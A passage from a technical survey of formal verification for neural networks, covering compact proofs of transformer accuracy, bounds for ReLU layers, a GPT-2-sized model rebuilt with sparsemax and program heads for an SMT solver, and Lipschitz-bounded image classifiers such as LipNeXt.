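Another way is to minimise parts of the margin separately, but this can ignore how they depend on each other. Suppose we want to minimise −y plus (y + z), where y lies between 0 and 10 and z lies between 0 and 1. The separate minima are −10 and 0, which add up to −10, although the true minimum is 0. Gross and colleagues first move the average of the second part over z, which is y + ½, into the first part. The minima are then ½ and −½, which add up to 0, the true minimum. This works well when the second part depends only weakly on z, and it raised the accuracy they could prove with one of the shorter methods from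 34.9% to 70.2%.

The attention scores allow a further simplification because the table of scores for every pair of numbers has 64 nearly identical rows, so a single row describes most of it. The table is close to rank one, and its largest component is about 600 times the size of the next.

The table shows the results for K = 4, where d is the number of entries per vector. The ± figures are standard deviations over the 151 models.

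| Proof | Cost grows as | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | vᴷ⁺¹Kd | 140 trillion | 99.92% ± 0.15 |
| At most three different numbers | v³K² | 34 million | 95.3% ± 0.9 |
| No combinations of three | v²K² + v²d | 2 million | 70.2% ± 3.3 |
| The same, with rank-one attention scores | v²K² + vd² + v²d | 4 million | 67.5% ± 3.5 |
| The same, with a cheaper error bound | v²K² + vd + v²d | 2 million | 31.6% ± 3.7 |

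Doubling the vocabulary would multiply the computation required for brute force by 32, for the second proof by 8, and for the others by about 4. The last two proofs save no computation at this size. Their operation counts still include the term v²d because Gross and colleagues found no way to bound the copying step with less computation than multiplying out its matrices.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, 100 of which avoid combinations of three numbers. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds. They also relied on more knowledge of the model, measured by how few numbers a proof has to take from the model without explanation. Brute force needs 64 scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers. The second proof needs about 2¹⁴, and the shorter ones need 2¹² to 2¹³. For proofs of the same type, the bounds tended to be tighter when the model's attention scores were closer to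 rank one, because the proof's description of the model was then more accurate.

The advantage over brute force grows quickly with the length of the input. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models on longer inputs and estimated their true accuracy by sampling.

| K | Vocabulary | Estimated accuracy | At most three different numbers | No combinations of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 99.9% | 94.1% ± 1.1 | 70.5% ± 3.1 |
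| 10 | 64 | 99.9% | 91.4% ± 2.1 | 67.4% ± 2.8 |
| 10 | 128 | 99.7% | 88.2% ± 1.2 | 62.2% ± 3.1 |
| 20 | 64 | 99.5% | 88.4% ± 4.0 | 56.1% ± 4.3 |

For K = 20, brute force would need about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, while the proof of 88.4% accuracy took less than two minutes. All these proofs assume exact arithmetic, and Gross and colleagues left rounding errors to future work.

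### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle to the proof was the part of the weights that no explanation covers. The table of attention scores is a product of four matrices: the embeddings, the query matrix, the key matrix and the embeddings again. Replacing the product with a rank-one table causes only a small error. Replacing each of the four matrices separately would take less computation, but the bound must allow for the worst possible combination of the four errors. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proven accuracy was trivial.

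For example, suppose each entry of the four error matrices is randomly 1 or −1. With 32 entries per vector, each entry of their product is a sum of 32³, or 32,768, terms, each 1 or −1. Most of these terms cancel, so the sum typically has a magnitude of about √32,768, or 181. A bound based only on the size of each entry must allow for all the terms having the same sign, so it is about 181 times too large. Multiplying out the matrices would reveal the cancellation, but the shorter proof is supposed to avoid that computation.

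Gross and colleagues suspect that the way such errors cancel often has no short explanation, in which case the problem would get worse with every layer. They suggest settling for guarantees about typical errors instead of the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the work as a step towards alternatives. Jason Gross said in episode 40 of the podcast AXRP (2025) that the project began as a way to obtain proofs and, because proofs are so hard to get, became a way to measure how good an explanation is.

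### ReLU layers in modular addition

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies the approach to a ReLU layer. The transformers in the paper add two numbers modulo 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Their attention weights are fixed, so a layer of 512 ReLUs is the only nonlinear part.

These models represent a number a as an angle ka, for a few frequencies k. Attention averages the two inputs, which gives the angle k(a + b)/2, but the answer depends on k(a + b), so the ReLU layer has to double the angle. Yip and colleagues found that each ReLU reads the angle with its own shift φ and affects the output with a shift of about 2φ. Together, the ReLUs approximate the integral

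∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

taken over φ from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each ReLU contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve.

The explanation makes it possible to bound the layer's error in time proportional to the number of ReLUs, without running through the 3,481 possible inputs. After splitting off the linear half of the ReLU, the remaining curve has a slope of at most 2, so the widths and positions of the rectangles limit how far their total can be from the integral. For the four frequencies in the main model, the upper bounds on the error range from 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, while the actual errors are only 3% to 5%. The bounds leave out the fact that too many rectangles in one stretch partly make up for too few in the next, and Yip and colleagues know of no efficient way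 to include this effect.

The method also works on other copies of the model. In 100 of 151 copies, the input and output frequencies of the ReLUs all matched. These models used 358 frequencies in total, and the actual errors were below 10% for 82% of them. For those frequencies, the median bound was 40%, compared with 85% for a simpler bound that ignores the explanation. These bounds only limit how far the layer departs from the integral, so they don't prove accuracy.

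### Proofs as a test of explanations

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to compare explanations of how a network works. They trained 100 networks, each with one hidden layer of ReLUs and no attention, to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 such rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs. Earlier researchers had given two different accounts of such networks.

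Wu and colleagues build an idealised network that follows their explanation exactly. Its score for an answer z to the inputs x and y depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ undoes x. This combination changes nothing when z is the correct answer, and only then. Running the idealised network on one pair of inputs therefore gives its margin, the gap between the correct answer's score and the next highest, for every pair. The program then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. Wherever this bound is smaller than the margin, the real network must also be right.

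The proof took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for testing every pair. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half. Inspection showed that 45% of the networks did not match the explanation. For the rest, the average proven accuracy was 91.7%. One of the earlier accounts, based on groups of rearrangements that a ReLU treats alike, proved nothing for any network.

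Wu and colleagues regard a high bound as strong evidence for an explanation, but a bound of zero as only weak evidence against it. A bound of zero can also result from a true but incomplete explanation, or from a wasteful way of turning the explanation into a proof.

### More layers and longer inputs

Gross and colleagues needed a new proof strategy for their task, and writing one by hand for every model would be impractical. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build a proof from a crosscoder, a tool that learns to describe a network's activity in many layers with one set of features. If εₗ is the error of this description at layer l, then

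εₗ ≤ Kₗεₗ₋₁ + the new error at layer l,

where Kₗ is a Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the layer can magnify a change in its input. If every layer had a bound of 10, an error of 0.01 could grow to 10 after three layers. Normalization alone can have a bound of about 316, as calculated earlier.

The experiments used a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. Part of the error comes from several features acting on the same unit. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's average share of a unit's input from 30% to 60% and made the description almost no worse. The bounds are informative within a single feed-forward layer, but not for the whole model.

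Zhang and colleagues handle several layers with normalization, but only for small changes to one input. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call scaling compact proofs to much larger models an open problem. They mention work in progress that further trains networks to match their explanations, which might reduce the unexplained errors. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (August 2026) still described proofs of this kind as limited to small models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) instead uses a solver to check circuits in a GPT-2-sized model.

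Researchers have made more progress on input length. Verifying transformers on inputs of any length is undecidable in general, but it can still be possible for a particular network. For example, each step of adding two binary numbers depends only on the current two digits and a carry. These have eight possible combinations, so a network that produces the right digit and carry for all eight will correctly add numbers of any length.

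*Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) cites a recurrent network trained to add, which has been proved correct for inputs of every length. AI agents wrote and reviewed the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The network's training included the correct carry after every step of the addition, and a version that received feedback only after the last step remained unproven. The paper also reports blocks trained only on yes-or-no answers. Each block amounts to a finite table, and two finite computations on the table determine whether the block is correct for inputs of every size.

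## A GPT-2-sized model rebuilt for a solver

Most of the methods described so far look for better bounds on an existing network. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, the independent researcher Neel Somani instead replaced the parts of a GPT-2-sized transformer that make exact reasoning difficult. He then proved four properties of a small circuit in the modified model that closes quotation marks. A circuit here is a subset of a model's components that is enough to perform one task.

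Somani designed the model for an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a list of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. The solver proves a property by showing that no input violates it. Reluplex is a solver of this kind for ReLU networks. The table lists the replacements.

| Original part | Replacement | What the solver no longer faces | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Sparsemax | Exponentials and a division | Cases for which positions get any attention |
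| GELU | LeakyReLU | A smooth curve | Two linear pieces per unit |
| Layer normalization | BandNorm | A square root and a division | Many linear pieces |
| Layer normalization (later version) | A constant divisor | All nonlinear steps in normalization | Nothing |
| Query-key scoring | A short program | Products of two varying quantities | A fixed rule for choosing positions |

LeakyReLU returns x when x is positive and a small multiple of x when it is negative. As with ReLU, a solver can represent it exactly by splitting it into two linear cases at zero.

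### Sparsemax

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, introduced sparsemax as an alternative to softmax that can give some positions a weight of exactly zero. Of all lists of non-negative weights that add up to one, it picks the list closest to the scores in Euclidean distance. If position i has the score sᵢ, its weight is

max(sᵢ − τ, 0),

with the threshold τ chosen so that the weights add up to one. For the scores 1, 0.6 and −1, τ is 0.3 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Softmax would give about 0.55, 0.37 and 0.07.

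To see why sparsemax is piecewise linear, suppose we know which k positions have a positive weight. Since their weights add up to one, τ equals the sum of their scores minus 1, divided by k. This is linear in the scores, so the weights are too. The formula changes only when a position joins or leaves the group, and there are finitely many possible groups. With two positions whose scores are t and 0, the first position's weight is

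ReLU((t + 1)/2) − ReLU((t − 1)/2).

This is 0 for t below −1, rises linearly to 1 at t = 1, and stays at 1 after that. Softmax gives the sigmoid of t instead.

Sparsemax is piecewise linear only in the scores, however, and each score is a product of a query and a key. If both are single numbers q and k, sparsemax gives a weight of (qk + 1)/2 between its two bends. The head multiplies this weight by a value v, which produces the term qkv/2. If q, k and v all vary with the input, this term is nonlinear, and splitting sparsemax into cases does not make it linear.

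Verification also remains NP-hard in the worst case. Ataei's maximum-cut proof requires only that the attention weight increase with the score, which the sparsemax weight does between −1 and 1.

### Earlier exact proofs with sparsemax

*Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020) had already used sparsemax for exact verification. It replaced softmax with sparsemax in a network that allocates goods to bidders, because softmax is hard to represent exactly in an integer program.

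*Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to attention. Its transformer warns a driver when a car is about to leave its lane. It reads 14 measurements ten times within one second and predicts whether the car will drift left, drift right or stay. The team looked for the smallest change to the measurements that alters the prediction, which gives the exact robustness radius instead of a lower bound.

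They wrote the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. They used binary variables, which can only be 0 or 1, to sort the scores and record which positions get attention, and quadratic constraints to represent the products of queries, keys, weights and values. They also dropped the division in layer normalization, as Shi and colleagues had done. Even with changes allowed only at the last of the ten moments, a one-layer model produced about 4,000 linear constraints, 700 quadratic constraints and 2,500 binary variables.

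On five test inputs, Gurobi took 2,367 seconds on average and timed out on some. Two changes reduced the average to 223 seconds. The first was to compute a tighter range for each attention weight, using the fact that a weight is lowest when its own score is lowest and all the others are highest. The second was to search the smallest perturbations first and widen the search only if there was no counterexample among them.

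The replacement did not reduce accuracy. The one-layer model predicted the direction correctly 98.3% of the time with sparsemax and 98.0% with softmax. But the transformers were less robust than ordinary ReLU networks of similar size. With a small limit on the total change, the ReLU networks were provably robust on all 100 inputs tested and the transformers on 69.

These networks had about 1,600 neurons. GPT-2 small has more than 36,000 feed-forward units per token, plus the products in its attention heads.

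### Replacing normalization

Somani's first replacement for layer normalization, Signed L1 BandNorm, controls the size of a vector without dividing by anything that depends on the input. It subtracts the mean, then adjusts the positive and negative entries separately to keep the total on each side within a fixed band. If a total is too large, BandNorm subtracts a threshold from every entry on that side and cuts off the result at zero, much as sparsemax does. If a total is too small, it raises the nonzero entries by a limited amount. BandNorm then joins the two sides, subtracts the mean again, and applies a learned scale and shift.

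For example, the vector (3, 1, −2, −2) has mean zero. Its positive entries and its negative entries each total 4 in magnitude, which exceeds an upper limit of 2 per side. Subtracting a threshold of 1 from each entry's magnitude brings both totals down to 2 and gives (2, 0, −1, −1). Every step is linear once we know which entries are positive and which exceed the threshold in magnitude.

Simpler designs did not work. When Somani rescaled each entry and clipped it to a fixed range, the model was stable only briefly, because nothing controlled the overall size of the vector. Scaling in discrete jumps made training diverge. Another version trained stably but flattened large entries so much that the model performed poorly.

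BandNorm trained well enough but made robustness harder to prove. In a small test model, half of the inputs for each task lay close to a boundary between two of BandNorm's linear pieces, though Somani observed this even split in only one training run. The verifier could prove robustness only if the final BandNorm stayed on one piece throughout the perturbation set, so it returned no answer for the inputs near a boundary, although no search found a counterexample. A matched model without normalization had no such boundaries, and the verifier proved the property directly. A piecewise-linear operation can therefore still be difficult for this method.

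The later GPT-2-sized model has no normalization. Somani trained it with ordinary layer normalization, then gradually replaced each standard deviation with a constant, much as Baroni and colleagues did with standard GPT-2 models. The constants ranged from about 0.03 in the early layers to 0.3 near the output, so one value for the whole model would not have worked. The neighbouring weights can absorb a constant divisor, so the model no longer needs a separate normalization step.

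### The price in language modelling

The table compares the versions by their loss on OpenWebText. All of them have the size of GPT-2 small.

| Model | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (softmax, GELU, layer normalization) | 3.1340 | |
| Sparsemax | 3.1973 | 0.0633 |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 3.1969 | 0.0629 |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU, normalization removed | 3.2056 | 0.0716 |
| BandNorm | 3.3180 | 0.1840 |
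| BandNorm, sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 3.3300 | 0.1960 |

Switching to LeakyReLU did not measurably increase the loss, while BandNorm increased it almost three times as much as sparsemax did. Removing normalization added only 0.009, but it involved training on another 1.3 billion tokens, which may hide part of the increase. The total increase of 0.072 is larger than the gap of 0.05 that Heimersheim considers significant.

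The models also did worse on other text. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the baseline had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 53.0, against 55.7 with sparsemax and 61.9 with BandNorm. The original GPT-2 scored 31.0 under the same procedure, so even the baseline was much weaker than GPT-2 outside its training data.

Attention with exact zeros does not necessarily make a model perform worse. *AdaSplash* (2025) describes a GPT-2 model of 124 million parameters that uses entmax, a family of functions between softmax and sparsemax. Its validation loss was 3.263, slightly better than the 3.283 of a softmax model trained on the same data. *AdaSplash-2* (2026) reports that entmax models of 350 million and 1 billion parameters matched or beat softmax models on downstream accuracy.

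A solver would gain less from these models, though. Duarte, Couceiro and Treviso (2026), in *EntmaxKV*, give the general formula for the weight,

max((α − 1)sᵢ − τ, 0)^(1/(α−1)).

With α = 2, this is sparsemax. Both AdaSplash papers use α = 1.5, which makes the exponent 2. The positive weights are then quadratic in the scores, which adds products to a problem that already has too many.

### Replacing attention scores with programs

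Using BandNorm, sparsemax and LeakyReLU, Somani could verify circuits from a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. The transformer had learned to close quotation marks and to choose between square and curly closing brackets. Each task had 128 possible inputs, and the two circuits had three and six edges, which are connections between components such as an attention layer and the output. The solver proved all the intended properties. The same approach was intractable for circuits from the GPT-2-sized model because of the products in attention, the width of the network, the length of the texts and the number of cases that sparsemax and BandNorm create.

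The later version therefore removes the products of queries and keys from selected heads. A short program instead decides which positions each of these heads attends to. The program can refer to particular tokens, positions in the text, and fixed distances between positions, and can combine these conditions with "and", "or" and "not". For example, it could select the position of the opening quotation mark. Each head keeps its learned value and output matrices.

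In the small model, Somani measured the encoding cost per circuit edge, which indicates how large the solver's problem is:

| Version | Encoding cost per edge |
|---|---|
| BandNorm | 113,000 |
| No normalization | 66,000 |
| No normalization, program heads | 31,000 |

The first two figures are for the same five-edge quote circuit. The third comes from circuits that Somani extracted again after installing the programs, so it is only roughly comparable to the first two.

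Installing a program does not guarantee that the model will use it. When Somani trained the small model further on the task alone, it could learn to solve the task through other heads instead. Training against reliance on one head at a time could shift the computation to yet another head. Somani finally succeeded by switching program heads off during training, singly and together, and requiring the model to fail the task without them. Even then, Somani sometimes had to find and block new ways for the model to bypass the program.

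In the GPT-2-sized model, he avoided this by freezing everything except the value and output matrices of the program heads. With those heads switched off, the model is identical before and after calibration, so calibration cannot have created a way to bypass the program.

### The quote-closing proof

The resulting quote circuit has three edges. Somani proved four properties of it for 1,280 fixed prompts:

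- On every prompt, the circuit prefers the same closing mark, single or double, as a simple reference program.
- Changing content that is irrelevant to the task does not change the circuit's choice. This covers pairs of prompts that Somani specified.
- Each of the three edges is necessary, meaning that deleting it changes the choice on at least one prompt.
- Small changes to the circuit's final vector do not change the choice.

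The proof took 66.61 seconds. Simplifying the circuit's matrices in exact fractions took about 16 seconds, and processing the prompts took the remaining 50, at about 0.04 seconds each. For a given prompt, the program fixes the attention weights, and the sign of each LeakyReLU's input determines which linear piece applies, so only arithmetic remains. The solver spent no measurable time on the comparisons because there was nothing left to search. As a check, Somani also gave the solver the full problem for eight of the prompts, with every intermediate variable included, and got the same results.

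The fourth property is the only one that covers infinitely many cases, and its proof is short. Let r be the final vector, and let w₁ and w₂ be the output vectors for the correct and the wrong quotation mark. The model has no final normalization, so the margin is

m = (w₁ − w₂)·r,

plus a constant if the output layer has one. Suppose every entry of r can change by at most ε. An entry of w₁ − w₂ with magnitude c can then lower the margin by at most εc, and the worst change does this in every entry at once. The total drop is ε times the sum of the magnitudes, which is the L1 distance between w₁ and w₂. The choice therefore stays the same as long as

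ε < m / ‖w₁ − w₂‖₁.

For example, if w₁ − w₂ is (2, −1, 0.5) and the margin is 0.7, the radius is 0.7/3.5 = 0.2. The radius can't be larger because changing each coordinate by 0.2 in its worst direction brings the margin to zero. The formula applies directly here because the step is already linear. Linear bound propagation ends with the same formula, but applies it to the network's input after bounding every layer in between.

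### How much the proof covers

The continuous guarantee thus begins after all the attention and feed-forward layers in the circuit. Unlike the proofs for small text transformers, it doesn't cover changes to the embeddings. Hadad, Katz and Bassan give a stronger kind of guarantee for circuits in image classifiers in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). They run the circuit and the full network on the same input and use α,β-CROWN to prove that the outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other for every image in a region. Circuits found by testing sample images often failed this check, even for tiny changes. Their networks are standard vision benchmarks, which are far easier for current verifiers to handle than a GPT-2-sized transformer.

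The other three properties concern a finite list of prompts, so running the circuit on each prompt, with and without each edge, would also show whether they hold. Somani acknowledges this for the 128-input tasks, where he treats the first property mainly as a check on the encoding. By contrast, the compact proofs for the largest-number task cover far more inputs than their programs process. The quote proof also compares only two tokens, so it does not show that the model would output a quotation mark.

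The proof also doesn't show how the circuit would do on new prompts. Somani first tried a stricter procedure that selected circuits on one set of prompts and tested them once on another. The quote circuit got one test prompt wrong, and the procedure stopped there. The 1,280 prompts in the final proof combine both sets, and Somani used all of them to choose the program, calibrate the model and extract the circuit.

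Choosing the right closing bracket was harder, and the circuit for it was exact only when it included all 144 of the model's attention heads. Simple rules about tokens and positions may not be enough, because finding the bracket that is still open requires tracking which ones have closed. Somani suggests adding operations that scan the text or maintain a small stack.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a quote-closing circuit with nine edges, found in a model trained so that nearly all its weights are zero. Each edge in that circuit is a single weight. One unit detects a quotation mark, another records its type, and an attention head later copies the type to the end of the string. Somani's three edges connect whole components, each of which can contain thousands of weights, so the lower edge count does not make his circuit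 simpler.

The proof also applies to exact fractions, not the rounded arithmetic the running model uses. Removing normalization changes the order of operations, so in the 16-bit format common in training, the two algebraically equivalent versions could appear to differ substantially. Somani merged the weights in 64-bit arithmetic and compared the models in 32-bit arithmetic before exporting the fractions.

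A solver can be more informative when an explanation is wrong. In a separate experiment, Somani trained small ReLU networks to imitate circuits that were too hard to encode, then searched for short programs that matched them. One program for quotation marks agreed with every example in the data set, but the solver found a three-token text on which it differed from the circuit. Given a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks, the program chose a double mark and the circuit chose a single one. No program of the permitted form matched the circuit on every input. For a bracket-counting task, the solver proved that a program and the imitating network agreed on all inputs up to the chosen length.

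### Programs in ordinary language models

The proof for the GPT-2-sized model does not encode the frozen parts outside the circuit. Somani therefore suggests that program heads might also work in models trained with ordinary softmax, which would avoid the drawbacks of sparsemax, but he has not yet tested this.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, show how closely programs can imitate attention heads in such models. They gave a language model summaries of each head's attention patterns on simple stories and asked it to write Python programs that reproduce them. This produced 1,664 programs for four models, including GPT-2 small and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and cost about $150. When they replaced a quarter of the heads with programs in the three models that generate text, perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average, which corresponds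 to an increase of about 0.15 in the loss.

Part of this success comes from heads that contribute little. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, deleting the best-matched heads did no more harm than replacing them with programs, up to about a quarter of all heads. Beyond that point, replacement did less harm than deletion. The programs only approximate the heads, and Hayes and colleagues measured their effect on sample texts without proving a bound on the error. A proof that relied on one of these programs would therefore apply only to the modified model.

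## Networks with a built-in limit on sensitivity

Somani rebuilt a transformer so that a solver could reason about it exactly. Another way to design a network for proof is to limit in advance how quickly its output can change. A function F is K-Lipschitz if, for any two inputs x and x′,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖,

where the bars stand for Euclidean length.

Suppose F computes a classifier's scores, and the correct class leads its strongest rival by a margin m. Moving the input by a distance r moves the vector of scores by at most Kr. The shortest way to close the gap is to lower the first score by m/2 and raise the second by m/2, which moves the vector by m/√2. The answer therefore can't change as long as

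r < m/(√2 K).

With K = 1 and a margin of 0.5, the certified radius is about 0.35. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks, that this certificate takes only one run of the network, because the margin is already in the output. It requires no relaxation or splitting. The formula gives a lower limit on the true radius, which may be much larger, so it does not contradict the NP-hardness results.

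A large margin doesn't guarantee robustness unless the Lipschitz constant K is small. Around one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues found that an ordinary network's margin of 10.2 fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. For a 1-Lipschitz network, they certified a radius of about 0.24 around the same image.

### Multiplying the bounds of the layers

If one layer has a Lipschitz bound of K₁ and the next has a bound of K₂, the first turns a distance r into at most K₁r, and the second turns that into at most K₂K₁r. The product of the layers' bounds is therefore a bound for the whole network. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh each have a bound of 1. The tightest bound for a weight matrix is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector.

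This product can be far too large. Suppose one matrix doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next matrix does the opposite. Together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true bound is 1, but the product is 4. After ten such pairs, the product exceeds a million.

Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they only rotate or reflect vectors, which preserves their length. No layer stretches a vector that another then shrinks, and the product of the layers' spectral norms is exactly 1 at any depth.

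Capping each matrix's largest singular value at 1 would also keep the product at 1, but some directions could then shrink at every layer. The scores would change more slowly than the bound allows, making the margins and certified radii smaller than necessary. In the ideal two-class network, the score rises by exactly 1 for each unit of distance from the boundary between the classes, so the certificate equals the true distance. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves that if a network with capped weights has this slope of 1 almost everywhere, its weight matrices can be replaced with orthogonal ones, whose singular values all equal 1, without changing what the network computes.

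### From ReLU to sorting

ReLU suits branch and bound because one split makes it exact, but it is a poor choice for these networks because it turns every negative input into zero, which erases the differences between them. For example, a ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with the weights (1, −1) before the ReLUs and (1, 1) after them. Each set of weights has a sensitivity bound of √2, so the bound for the whole network is 2, although |x| never changes faster than x does. Scaling both sets down to a bound of 1 makes the network compute |x|/2, which halves every margin.

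Anil and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. Suppose the weights have bounds of at most 1, and each activation acts on one number at a time, never decreases, and is 1-Lipschitz. If the network's slope is 1 almost everywhere, the network must be linear. The theorem covers sigmoid and tanh as well as ReLU. In experiments, ReLU networks under a tight limit kept most of their units positive, which preserved the slope but reduced their capacity to represent nonlinear functions.

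An alternative activation function, GroupSort, divides the numbers in a layer into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges a vector's entries, so it preserves the vector's length. With groups of two, GroupSort returns the larger number and then the smaller, which is enough to compute |x| exactly. The first layer turns x into (x, −x)/√2, sorting gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the last layer subtracts the second entry from the first and divides by √2. The first and last layers each have a sensitivity bound of 1.

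A residual connection can also compensate for ReLU's zero slope on negative inputs. The expression x − 2ReLU(x) equals −|x|, whose slope has magnitude 1 everywhere except at zero. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that residual ReLU networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded set of inputs.

Sorting also has a limitation, because it is still piecewise linear. For example, the score max(x, y) is positive unless both numbers are zero or less. At (1, 1) the score is 1, so the certified distance is 1, but the nearest point where the score stops being positive is (0, 0), which is √2 away. In d dimensions, the true distance can be √d times the certified one. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) shows that this problem affects all piecewise linear networks. A larger network can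 approximate the rounded boundary that the certificate needs at such corners, but this uses up capacity. Leino suggests developing smooth activation functions instead, whereas exact solvers need piecewise linear ones. Sigmoid and tanh would not be enough by themselves, since they face the same limit as ReLU.

### LipNeXt

Most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters, and larger ones gained little. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach to image classifiers with 1 and 2 billion parameters.

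The first difficulty was training. An ordinary training step adds a small matrix to the weights, which makes them no longer orthogonal. LipNeXt instead multiplies the weights by the exponential of a small matrix A that equals minus its own transpose. This exponential is always a rotation, so the weights stay orthogonal. Computing it exactly is slow, but for small steps

I + A + A²/2

is a good approximation, where I is the identity matrix. For a rotation by 0.01 radians in the plane, it changes lengths by only about one part in a billion. The small errors still add up, so once per pass through the training data the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about one percentage point.

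The second difficulty was moving information between parts of an image. The sensitivity of attention is hard to limit, so LipNeXt uses shifts instead. At each position in the image, it moves one sixteenth of the entries one step up, and the same share down, left and right. Entries that leave one edge reappear at the opposite edge. A shift only rearranges numbers, so it preserves length. Hu and colleagues prove that, among convolutions that act on one channel at a time and wrap around at the edges, only shifts preserve length, apart from a possible change of sign. Orthogonal matrices before and after the shift mix the entries, so that different information moves in each layer.

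The shifts follow a fixed rule, whereas attention weights depend on the content. Even so, removing the shifts reduced a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting all the entries instead of a quarter of them gave 79.0%, perhaps because this obscured where each feature came from.

The activation function, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fixed share β of the entries and leaves the rest unchanged. The theorem about ReLU does not apply to it because the absolute value first falls and then rises. When β is one half, β-Abs with a suitable rotation before and after it gives the same result as sorting pairs. The default β of three quarters gave a certified accuracy of 73.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 72.7% for sorting.

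The table shows LipNeXt's results. The radius is the largest Euclidean change to the image, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

| Data set | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 million | 81.5% | 36/255 | 71.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 36/255 | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 36/255 | 81.7% |
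| ImageNet | 1 billion | 55.9% | 36/255 | 40.3% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 36/255 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 billion | 40.2% | 1 | 21.1% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 41.0% | 1 | 22.4% |

The best LipNeXt model comes close to the clean accuracy of ordinary CIFAR-10 models, which Leino notes is above 95%. The gap on ImageNet is much wider. ResNet-50, a standard classifier with about 25 million parameters, classifies about 76% of images correctly, far more than LipNeXt does with 80 times as many parameters.

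On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, widening LipNeXt from 64 million to 1 billion parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On the full data set, the 2-billion-parameter model reached 22.4% at this radius, compared with 14.2% for an earlier, much smaller Lipschitz network. At radius 36/255, LipNeXt led the best earlier model by only half a percentage point, but that model had also trained on generated images, which LipNeXt did not use.

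On CIFAR-10, increasing the network from 64 to 256 million parameters lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting on a small data set. After training on additional images from a diffusion model, the 512-million-parameter version reached 55.8% certified accuracy at the same radius.

These radii are small. On a CIFAR-10 image, a change of 36/255 spread evenly over all 3,072 values is about two thirds of a brightness step per value. On an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it is less than a tenth of a step, and a radius of 1 is about two thirds of a step. A radius of 36/255 also covers changes concentrated in a few pixels, such as 36 steps in a single value.

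Rounding can invalidate these certificates too, and so can an unfinished calculation. A common method for estimating a matrix's largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early makes K too small and the radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of one published certifier that found exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits as robust, but attacks found counterexamples within the certified distance for an even larger share. Brau and colleagues also note that LipNeXt trains in reduced precision, so its bound depends on the arithmetic used throughout training.

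### Attention has no global limit

Sensitivity is harder to limit in transformers. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant K over all inputs. The cause is the multiplication of queries by keys rather than softmax, whose output moves at most half as far as the scores do, according to *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025).

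Suppose three positions hold the numbers t, c and −c, and each attention score is the product of two of these numbers. When t is 0, all of the first position's scores are zero, so it outputs the plain average of the three numbers, which is also 0. Raising t slightly moves attention from −c to c. A larger c makes attention move faster and also increases the difference between the values it moves between. The slope of the output at t = 0 is

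(1 + 2c²)/3,

which is 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100. Since c can be any size, there is no limit.

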